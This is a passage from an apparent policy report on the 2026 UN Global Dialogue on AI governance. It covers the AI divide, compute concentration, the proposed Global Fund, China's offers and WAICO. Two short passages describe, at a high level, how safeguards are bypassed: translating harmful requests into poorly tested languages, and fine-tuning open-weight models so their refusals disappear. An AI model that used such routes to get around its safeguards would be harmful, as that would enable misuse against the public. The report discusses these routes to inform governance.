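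Bogantes and Finlay took up one part of the critique in their closing remarks, which were meant to inform the Co-Chairs' Summary. Both said that tests should reflect linguistic diversity, and both supported incident reporting. They did not mention credit scoring, digital identity, welfare or labour. The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue reported convergence on capacity, which African speakers had requested most often, but a country can gain engineers and data centres without giving anyone a way to appeal against an automated decision.

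### Would frontier risks hit Africa harder?

One reply to the critique is that African countries have more to lose from frontier risks. In *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu argue that Africa is more exposed to harm from AI and has limited infrastructure and influence. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Orembo's. Its author worries that international talks on AI governance will cover only economic regulation and leave out catastrophic risk. The author also says the people who work on AI safety in Africa "can be counted on two hands".

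The reasoning is that the damage from a threat depends partly on how well people can prevent it, notice it and recover. Suppose an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in common payment software. A large bank may fix it within hours. A small mobile money company may need weeks, and many of its customers may have no other way to pay. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), an account of a webinar, names weak cybersecurity as one reason people in African countries are so exposed. The Panel found the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI. It also noted that developers had given only selected organisations access to their best models for finding software flaws, so everyone else has to wait for others to find flaws and publish fixes.

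Frontier risks are also an African concern. Representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya were among the advisers to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*.

This is a good reason for Africa not to ignore frontier models, but Orembo does not claim that it can. It also does not answer her point about institutions, because weak regulators and overstretched hospitals make both kinds of harm worse. The disagreement is about how to use very few experts. Frontier harms are less certain but could be far larger, while several of the harms on Orembo's list are probably happening already and would cost less to reduce.

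On language, the two sides want the same thing. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in a language its developers barely tested, an attacker anywhere could translate the request into that language and the answer back. Testing African languages would therefore also protect people outside Africa, which gives frontier developers a selfish reason to pay for it.

Both sides also need more people who can test AI systems. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to the trade and development initiative eTrade for all. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone. She wants it to include civil society groups because they often hear about harms before officials do.

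A regional institute would make better use of scarce experts, but it would not automatically get access to unreleased models. Existing institutes rely on voluntary agreements with companies, and an African one would have less bargaining power than the British or American institutes. It could start by testing products that are already public. Nigatu and colleagues, for example, did not need Google's permission to check how its translator handled the word "antibiotics".

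## Who controls AI computing power, and what did countries want done about it?

Most of the computing power behind advanced AI is in the United States, and a few companies control each step of its supply. In Geneva, developing countries asked for money, training, technology and a say in setting the rules. They got a new network of training centres but were still waiting for the $3 billion fund that Guterres had proposed in February.

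### Why compute decides who can train frontier models

Training a language model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The developer has the model predict the next token in a text, measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and every token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, this gives:

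6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 120 trillion trillion operations

If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a job that takes a company with 100,000 chips about five weeks would take a university with 100 chips about 95 years. Even if the university had better ideas, it could not test them at that scale.

Data and engineers matter too, but skills and methods spread more easily than chips because engineers can change jobs and researchers can publish their work. Better methods also make a given level of AI ability cheaper to reach over time, which helps countries that are content to be a year or two behind. They help less with reaching the frontier, because the leading companies can use the same methods on far more chips. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

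The chips come through a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips for other companies, including Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. Rather than rent chips, many customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines.

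| Step | Share of the world market, according to the Panel |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML: 80% or more |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC: 80% or more |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia: 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | Three largest companies: over 60% |
| Cloud services | Three largest companies: over 60% |
| Access to AI models through an API | Three largest companies: over 60% |

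Customers therefore have few alternatives if a supplier raises its prices or runs out of stock. Governments can also use the chain to put pressure on each other, as the United States does when it restricts exports of advanced chips. But no country controls the whole chain. American companies lead in chip design and cloud services but rely on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Brazil's technology ambassador suggested in Geneva that perhaps two countries could master every layer of AI, though even that estimate seems too high.

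### How unequal is the distribution?

The Panel's main evidence is data on the 500 largest known AI clusters, groups of chips that work together as one machine. In 2025, 75% of their computing power was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

The UN has 191 members apart from those two. If they shared the 10% equally, each would have about 0.05%, or about 1/1,400 of the United States' share. Most probably have less than that, and a typical member may have no cluster on the list, because a few rich countries are likely to host most of the 10%.

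The count covers only clusters that researchers know about, and companies and armed forces have reasons to keep some of theirs secret. It also leaves out small clusters, so a country with none of the 500 may still have enough chips for useful research.

The figures are also limited because they count machines by location, not by owner, so a data centre that an American company runs in Norway counts as Norwegian. Two civil society coalitions looked at control instead, and said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations hold "over 90 %" of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Saudi Arabia's minister told the plenary that two countries hold 90% of compute, which matches the total of the Panel's 75% and 15%. The coalitions' figure does not confirm the Panel's, because it measures corporate control rather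 than location.

Both location and ownership matter. The host government can tax a data centre, regulate it and, in an emergency, take it over. The owner decides from day to day who may use the chips and at what price. Norway would have some leverage over the American data centre, but Norwegian researchers would still have to pay to use it.

Notable AI models are a little less concentrated than computing power. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of them in 2025, those in China 35 and everyone else 13. China had about a third of the models but only 15% of the measured computing power. Chinese developers may have used their chips more efficiently, rented chips abroad or used clusters missing from the data. A country's measured share of computing power is thus only a rough guide to what its developers can achieve.

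Mohamed al-Menfi of Libya said that Africa has 1.4 billion people, 10% of the world's population, and fewer than 2% of its data centres, according to the United Nations transcript. But 1.4 billion is about 17% of the world's population. The error may have come from the speech, the interpretation from Arabic or the speech recognition. It understated the gap Menfi was describing, since Africa's share of data centres is less than an eighth of its share of people, rather than less than a fifth. The number of data centres is also a poor measure of computing power, because one large site can hold more AI chips than a hundred small ones.

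Bogantes, Costa Rica's minister, said Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but attract 1% of global investment in AI. The region has about 8% of the world's population, so its AI investment per person is roughly an eighth of the world average.

### Is the divide about access or capacity?

The Panel argued that the AI divide is about countries' capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it. Part of its argument is a chain of five stages between a technology and its economic effects. A tool for farmers could go through them like this:

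1. **Technology:** A developer builds a model that recognises crop diseases in photographs.
2. **Access:** Farm advisers can reach the model over a mobile network at a price they can afford.
3. **Adoption:** The advisory service trains its staff, adds data on local crops and changes how it works.
4. **Diffusion:** Services in other regions start to use the tool, some much sooner than others.
5. **Economic outcomes:** Harvests and incomes rise.

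Compute matters most in the first two stages. A government could pay for unlimited access and still gain nothing if its advisers don't trust the tool or have no local data to check it against. This is a good reason to spend on skills and institutions as well as chips.

Countries can use AI without building it themselves. Estonia has no frontier developer, but its schools use AI from OpenAI and Google. The case for building is more about power. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may find itself "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit", as the Panel put it. The supplier can raise the price, stop supporting a language or withdraw the service. The Panel mentioned the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute but gave no example, so the strength of this argument depends on how likely a government thinks such a withdrawal is.

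The Panel divided capacity into infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern AI. Many countries lack all three, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up. Moldova's ambassador said in Geneva that his country, a candidate for EU membership, lacks capacity in its public sector, companies and universities.

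### The second thematic discussion

Delegates discussed these questions on the afternoon of 6 July. A minister from Senegal, replacing the minister from Trinidad and Tobago whom the co-chairs had announced, led the session with Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation.

The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, told delegates that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the automated transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). Namibia's minister repeated the figure later in the session, so the software probably transcribed it correctly. Two economies host most of the investment in AI and semiconductors. The least developed and lower-middle-income countries get only 10% of investment in strategic sectors, which include clean energy and critical minerals. That is half their share in other industries.

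He said the gap exists because a data centre needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data, all in the same place. If one is missing, the investor goes elsewhere, so a country that fixes four of the five problems may attract no more investment than one that has fixed none.

Lesotho's deputy minister disagreed with the emphasis on compute. He said data was the main barrier, followed by skills, and that compute would become available once data and skills created demand for it. He said mobile networks cover all of Lesotho, but only half the population uses the internet, and some people walk long distances to charge a phone. His order of priorities makes sense for a country where expensive chips would otherwise sit unused. But UNCTAD's list suggests that demand alone would not be enough, since an investor would still want reliable electricity.

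Several speakers complained about training that did not lead to work or other participation. A speaker from a Philippine organisation that had trained over 400,000 people said that local governments often had no budget to employ the people it trained. She added that no amount of training "changes who owns the infrastructure AI runs on". Egypt's delegate proposed judging every capacity-building project by whether it leads to real participation, such as paid work, rather than by how many certificates it produces. This test would be easy to apply, and some of the programmes that other speakers praised might fail it. Speakers for several programmes said how many people they had trained, but not how many had found work.

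The main disagreement was over dependency. Algeria's minister said that a country without its own digital foundations will have to govern a technology it cannot shape, which he called dependency, not inclusion. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab replied that dependency is inevitable and exists in every sector. She said the important question is whether a country can manage it on its own terms, and she thought that local tools for testing AI would give countries leverage. Brazil's ambassador took a middle position, describing digital sovereignty as a gradual reduction of dependencies, with several suppliers and domestic alternatives where a country has an advantage.

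Aneja's position is the most realistic for small countries, since even the United States imports its most advanced chips. With the good tests she recommends, a government could learn that a foreign system works badly in its language, but it would then need another supplier.

The cloud companies could have said what discounts or credits they would offer. Amazon's cloud business was on the speakers' list, but its representative did not come forward when the chairs called. A Microsoft researcher, speaking as a member of the Panel, talked about local context.

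### What developing countries asked for

The broadest demands came from the G77 and China. Uruguay ran out of time in the plenary, but the Group of 77 (2026) published the full statement, which has four requests:

- make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres as well as training courses;
- put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice;
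- use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help;
- make the Panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies work together more closely.

The group expects the next AI divide to be about the capacity to "shape technology", which is close to the Panel's argument. Its demands were milder than its language. It asked for voluntary funding without naming a sum or the Global Fund for AI. This was probably a compromise, since its members include both possible donors and some of the world's poorest countries.

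The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run jointly by developing countries, went further. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) listed seven actions. The South Centre wanted states to establish the Fund, treat AI training data as a "sovereign resource" and make technology transfer mandatory. It also wanted open-source AI, more cooperation among developing countries, compatible rules that leave room for national policy, and a real part for poorer countries in setting standards. In April, it had told the co-chairs in its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that "access and benefit-sharing" would be one measure of the Dialogue's success.

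Two of these requests are hard to reconcile. Open-source developers depend on sharing data freely, while a government that treats data as a sovereign resource will want to restrict or charge for it. A country could share some data and protect the rest, but the South Centre did not say how to decide which data to share. Mandatory technology transfer is even less likely, because private companies own most of the technology.

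Kenya's minister asked for affordable compute, representative data, safe and accessible models, skills, a role in setting standards, and fair financing for regional infrastructure and public institutions. He warned that countries in the Global South would otherwise remain consumers of technology they had no part in shaping, and would bear risks created by others.

Bogantes asked for shared capacity, so that no country falls behind because it cannot afford advanced computing on its own. She also wanted countries to develop models suited to their own languages and institutions, and to keep a fair share of the value that AI creates. She said governments could help by becoming "market creators". She did not elaborate, but a government could, for example, promise to buy a local system that meets its needs, giving a small company a first customer.

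Zambia, speaking for a group of states it co-leads with China, asked for help building data centres and high-speed networks. It also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, a request presumably aimed at American chip controls, among other things.

### The Global Fund for AI

In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a fund and a capacity-building network. The fund would have invested in compute and models, and the network would have given researchers computing resources and data, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* (2024). In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for a report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity building but did not agree to create a fund.

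The July 2025 report aimed for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Guterres said it combined sources of support including philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships, according to the United Nations. He promised to consult governments and potential funders.

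At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to UN India. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion a year, and very few are that large.

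The sum is small for the task, equal to less than a day and a half of the year's spending on AI infrastructure, based on UNCTAD's figure. Divided equally among the 134 countries of the G77, it would give each a one-time payment of about $22 million. That could pay to train many teachers and officials, or for a modest computing cluster, but not to train a frontier model.

Guterres told the Dialogue that he would "shortly" submit recommendations on the Fund to the General Assembly. He was still promising them later in July, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Until governments agree on a design, it remains unclear who would sit on the Fund's board, whether donors would have more votes than recipients, and whether a company could contribute credits for its own cloud service. Such credits would be useful, but they could leave a country dependent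 on that company once they ran out.

There appears to be no public record of any government or company pledging money to the Fund. In the second thematic discussion, Bangladesh and Nepal supported it. Botswana's minister also asked for a global AI fund, although he spoke as if nobody had proposed one yet. All three would expect to receive money rather than give it. Japan and Australia, which could be donors, described their own training programmes and did not mention the Fund. Governments often prefer to run their own programmes because they can choose the partners and take the credit.

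Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate that autumn, and fair access was a prominent theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The obstacle is therefore not a lack of interest in AI.

### The capacity-building network

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has made more progress, probably because it costs less. More than 20 states had nominated centres by the time the Dialogue opened. China is one of them, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), and Brazil's ambassador said that two Brazilian institutions were joining.

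Membership is voluntary. The ambassador said that universities, laboratories and research centres would pool resources they already have, such as courses. This is less ambitious than the 2024 proposal, in which the network would have supplied compute and data to researchers around the world. Members may still share their computers, but a centre with a long queue of its own users has little reason to do so unless someone pays.

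### Should countries own compute, share it or rent it?

A national cluster gives a government the most control. It can keep health or tax records at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access. The Panel found that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and security. But a cluster costs nearly as much when idle as when busy, so if researchers use it only a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs almost five times as much as it would at full use. The chips also become outdated within a few years, and the government must then buy replacements from the same suppliers.

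Renting from a cloud provider avoids most of these costs. A start-up in Nairobi can rent ten chips for a week. The Panel suggested that cheaper API access and computing credits could help local developers. The disadvantages are that the bill is in foreign currency and the provider is subject to another country's laws.

Open-weight models reduce dependence on providers. Once a hospital has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back, and patients' data can stay in the building. The best such models are now Chinese, so the hospital still relies on foreign developers for the next version. Users can also remove a model's safeguards.

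Open models still require compute and skills. Egypt's delegate said that without them, an open model only moves the barrier "from cost to capability". Peru's delegate made almost the same point. Egypt has itself released an Arabic language model, Karnak, and built a legal assistant and a language tutor on it.

Most countries would probably do best to rent compute or use open models for ordinary work, and keep a small cluster for sensitive data and for testing the systems they buy. This would cost far less than trying to catch up with the frontier, and it would cover most of the uses delegates described, from farm advice to public services.

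Shared compute makes most sense for jobs that are too large for one country but well below frontier scale, such as training a model for a group of related languages. ICAIN, a network that connects researchers with computing power, is a small example already in operation. It put the African group Data Science Africa in touch with Swiss supercomputing centres when the group lacked the compute for a weather forecasting system for farmers. ICAIN's director said that a similar offer to UN organisations in Geneva was "completely overrun" within two months.

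Larger projects would be harder to organise. Brazil's ambassador mentioned the idea of a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built together. The Panel thought that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, money, energy and talent. Senegal's minister said that small countries cannot build their own AI and need a regional strategy. Members of such a project would have to agree on where to put the machine, who pays for its electricity and whose researchers use it first, but the discussion in Geneva did not reach these questions.

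## What did China offer?

China offered developing countries training, AI models that anyone can download, and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai. It did not specify any amount of money or computing power. Chinese officials presented the offer as a matter of fairness and also wanted countries to stop restricting one another's access to technology.

### The two statements in Geneva

China's industry minister spoke in the plenary on the morning of 6 July. The automated transcript calls him Li Shengli, but his name is Li Lecheng, as Ma and Yin (2026) give it in *Nation's AI-related tech continues to burgeon*. He made three proposals:

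1. **AI for all:** Every country has an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and China will help others to do so, especially in the Global South.
2. **Open-source cooperation:** Li said that Chinese models such as DeepSeek had made AI much cheaper to adopt, and promised to promote more of them. The transcript calls the other model he named "Kwang", which is almost certainly Qwen, from the company Alibaba.
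3. **Joint governance:** Countries should develop rules and standards by broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel.

China has a practical reason to prefer the UN: developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them negotiate alongside China. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, where rich countries wrote some of the earlier texts on AI. Li said less about risk. He wanted a balance between development and safety, and ethics reviews of new technology, but did not say which systems worried him.

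That afternoon Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in the discussion on AI divides. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

Other speakers in the same discussion meant more by sovereignty than Jia did. Algeria's minister wanted countries to have their own digital foundations, and Brazil's ambassador wanted some domestic alternatives. By Jia's definition, a country that buys all its AI from abroad is sovereign as long as nobody dictates which supplier it uses. That definition suits China, which has AI products to sell. It also addresses a real worry among the many governments that do not want to choose between American and Chinese technology.

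### What China means by fairness

At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). He also wanted governance to protect every country's right to develop AI.

This right can mean two things. One is that no country should stop another from building AI, which would rule out export controls on chips. The other is that rich countries should help poorer ones build it. Chinese officials ask for both, but the first would help China far more than it would help most of the countries it was addressing. If every chip restriction ended, Chinese companies could buy advanced chips in huge quantities, while Lesotho would still need the money, electricity and engineers to use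 them.

China's idea of fairness also includes respect for national conditions. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China promised to help countries develop AI "based on their own national conditions", according to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. China wrote in a 2026 paper on cyber governance that all countries may choose their own path in digital technology, including AI, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

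This makes sense for a country that cannot staff a European-style regulator. But it also gives a government that uses AI to monitor or censor its citizens a ready answer to critics. It would be hard to combine with the binding international rules that Luxembourg and Eswatini wanted.

China also objects to discriminatory access, where a supplier or its government refuses some countries what it sells to others. China does not always follow this principle itself. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics.

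### The Group of Friends

Zambia's ambassador made similar points in the plenary on behalf of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which Zambia and China lead together. The table compares the group's statement, taken from the United Nations transcript, with China's.

| Subject | China | Group of Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Equal for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system | Equal right to design, develop, deploy and use AI |
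| National choice | Countries choose their own AI products and path of development | Countries choose paths "suited to their national conditions" |
| Access | No coercion into taking sides | Non-discriminatory access to data; no unilateral economic measures that break international law |
| The UN | Main channel for AI governance | Central role in coordinating development cooperation |

The resemblance does not prove that China wrote the statement, because some of the language is older than the group. The sentence on unilateral economic measures closely follows one in the 2030 Agenda, the development plan that all UN members, including the United States, adopted in 2015. The objection covers only measures that break international law, and the United States considers its chip controls lawful, so a government could support the sentence without condemning those controls. China still benefits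 when Zambia reads it out, because the complaint sounds less self-interested from a country that does not make AI chips.

The group was more specific than Li in two areas. It wanted countries to share risk assessment tools and data from safety tests, which would help governments that cannot run such tests themselves. It did not say which data its own members would share. That same week, a Chinese research institute launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating models, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington.

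It also said that AI developers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, especially on data and "information security". In Kenya, for example, a foreign chatbot company could have to answer to the data protection authority. But China and Russia often use "information security" to cover harmful content as well as hacking, so the same sentence could support censorship.

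### What has China delivered?

China announced its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in September 2024. The plan has five "visions" and ten "actions" on subjects including digital infrastructure, datasets and safety. Its most measurable promise was to hold ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Li told delegates that China had carried out "concrete projects" under the plan, but he did not name any.

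There is some evidence of activity, though it is not always clear what belongs to the plan:

- **Training:** In the year before the Dialogue, the Fudan centre ran courses on subjects including AI ethics and security governance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). It also helped to set up a UN-backed capacity-building network, whose framework 19 countries and organisations signed that week.
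- **Language:** Chinese companies helped Laos to develop a large language model in Lao, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*.
- **Engineering:** In March, working engineers in Kenya took a five-day pilot course on AI, which China Daily presented as part of the wider effort. The World Federation of Engineering Organizations led the course, so China can claim only part of the credit. The federation hopes to train more than 100,000 African engineers in ten years.

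These examples show that courses took place and that Laos got a model, but not how much China spent, how many people finished a course or what they did with the training afterwards. Most of the accounts also come from Chinese state media or institutions involved in the work.

While presenting the Panel's chapter on governance, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, told the Dialogue that China had been able to "empower developing countries" through cooperation with the UN. He gave no example. An independent count of participants, with a follow-up a year later, would be better evidence and would also show whether the courses pass the test that Egypt's delegate proposed for such projects.

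### Xi's promises in Shanghai

Li had invited delegates to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 17 July, ten days after the Dialogue ended, and ran until 20 July. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). President Xi Jinping's opening speech, published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), contained more specific promises than either Chinese statement in Geneva.

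| Promise for the next five years | Who would benefit | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes | Developing countries | Participants use what they learned at work |
| Centres for applying AI | Southeast Asian, Arab, African and Latin American regional bodies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | The centres have budgets, staff and projects outside China |
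| MAZU, a weather warning system that uses AI | 30 countries | Warnings reach people before storms do |

Five thousand places is not many for the 134 countries of the G77, about 37 each over five years if divided equally. Kenya's minister said in Geneva that Kenya alone hopes to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 with a course from UNESCO and Oxford. A few months at a Chinese university could be worth more than a short course at home, but Xi did not say how long the programmes would last. China had already set up an AI centre with the BRICS countries in 2024, so the centres are not an entirely new idea.

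The weather system may be the most useful of the three. A country can benefit from a storm warning without training a model or owning many AI chips, and outsiders can check whether the warnings were early and accurate.

Xi did not mention the Global Fund for AI, and he offered no chips or computing time, although developing countries had asked in Geneva for affordable compute. China has much less computing power than the United States and cannot freely buy the best American chips, so it may have little to spare.

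The conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Tanner and colleagues noted that China's main economic planning agency released the cooperation plan, which covers eight areas, including computing and security. On safety, the conference documents propose open platforms where countries can share good practices, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. This proposal is compatible with what Li said in Geneva and equally general.

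### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

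China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela signed the treaty, along with ten African countries and others, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were also among the founders, but the United States was not. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

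By November, nearly four months after its founding agreement was signed, the organisation had 38 founding members but was not yet fully running. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

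WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). RCC is a body for communications authorities in former Soviet countries, six of which were among the first signatories.

These functions overlap with the Dialogue's topics, especially interoperability. WAICO includes far fewer countries than the Dialogue, but as a permanent organisation it could work on standards all year. If its members adopted Chinese technical standards, companies that wanted to sell to them might have to meet those standards.

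China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. Guterres gave this view some support by attending the signing and calling the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues, however, think China aims to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance.

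Li had told the Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel, but ten days later China was gathering signatures for WAICO, a separate organisation that it would host. Xiao (2026), a vice dean at Tsinghua University's AI governance institute in Beijing who defends China's approach, reported in *China's vision for global AI governance* that people at several meetings in Geneva had worried about increasingly fragmented governance. WAICO is so far too small and too new to replace anything, but it could add to that fragmentation unless its members bring its standards back to the UN.

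### The trade-offs of open-weight models

Li called the Chinese models open-source, but "open-weight" is more accurate. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen publish the trained parameters but not all the training data, which outsiders would need to rebuild the models or check everything they learned from.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says most countries depend on AI systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Open weights help with the last three problems. A university can study a model's internal activity, test it as often as it likes and adapt it to a local language without asking the developer, but it still cannot build the next model.

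The table compares the two kinds of model from a user's point of view.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer can end access | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Private data | Usually goes to the developer or a cloud company | Can stay on the user's own machines |
| Cost | A fee for use | Chips, electricity and engineers |
| Safeguards | The developer can update them and block abusive users | Users can remove them |
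| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse | The developer cannot see private use |

The cost of running a model depends heavily on its size. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory if each parameter uses two bytes. Engineers can compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, which cuts this to about 35 gigabytes, small enough for one powerful chip. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes even after compression, or at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small hospital could probably run the first model but not the second, so the best open models are not free to use even though anyone can download them for free.

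Removing the safeguards is much cheaper than training the model. Someone with the parameters can train it a little more on examples where it complies with dangerous requests, and the refusals largely disappear. A developer that later finds a better safeguard can include it in the next version but cannot add it to copies that people already have.

The same technique can remove behavior that users have good reason to dislike. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid or slant answers on subjects such as Taiwan. A newspaper in Nairobi could retrain an open model, but not a closed one, to answer questions on these subjects properly.

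Supporters of open models also point out that the best closed models are some months ahead. If companies have already used a closed model to fix software flaws, an open model that can later find the same flaws is less dangerous. This holds only if people install the fixes before then. Countries with few security staff are likely to install them more slowly, so some of the poorer states that gain most from free models may also be the most exposed to their misuse.

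Openness therefore makes most sense for models that translate, give farming advice or help with office work. The case for openness is weaker for a model that can break into payment systems, because the developer cannot undo its release. Xi said AI must always remain "under human control", and in the same speech he encouraged open source. He did not say what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after thousands of people have downloaded it. Testing models before release is the obvious answer, but China did not offer in Geneva or Shanghai to hold back models that fail the tests.

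### Influence or help?

Critics see the offer as a bid for influence. Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" when he proposed WAICO in 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the organisation as an attempt to challenge American influence over AI rules. China could also gain customers. Officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy Chinese cloud services, and companies can use free models to advertise their paid services.

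China's wish for relief from chip controls is the easiest motive to document. In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the speech that American-led restrictions have kept some of the most advanced technology out of China. The more governments treat unequal access to technology as unfair, the harder such restrictions are to defend.

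Supporters answer that China offers poorer countries something they can use now. Alex Gakuru, who directs a Kenyan centre for technology law, told the Fudan Development Institute that China works through partnership rather than aid, and gave the Lao language model as his main example. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

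China's offer to poorer states was probably more concrete than any the United States made that month. It had numbers, a deadline and models that people could already download, while the UN's proposed fund still had no known donors. But other countries also offered practical help. Britain, for example, was already working on AI tools in African languages.

For a government deciding whether to accept, the terms matter more than China's motives. A storm warning is just as useful if China provides it in the hope of winning UN votes. The important terms include who holds the data, whether local engineers can maintain the system, and whether the country can switch suppliers later.

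Some governments are already taking offers from both sides. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, according to Tanner and colleagues. In July it signed the WAICO agreement.

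## What role did the Gulf states play?

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spoke in Geneva for countries that have little AI of their own. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are also building some of the largest data centres outside the United States. These could give poorer countries another place to rent computing power, but some of the new capacity is for American customers, and the projects depend on American chips.

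### What the three ministers said

Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, asked whether the UN could accept a future in which two countries hold 90% of compute. He offered Saudi Arabia as a "partner of choice" for closing the gap and said the country would reach 6 gigawatts of capacity. His name appears incorrectly as Al-Zawahiri in the automated transcript; the correct name is in the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (2026).

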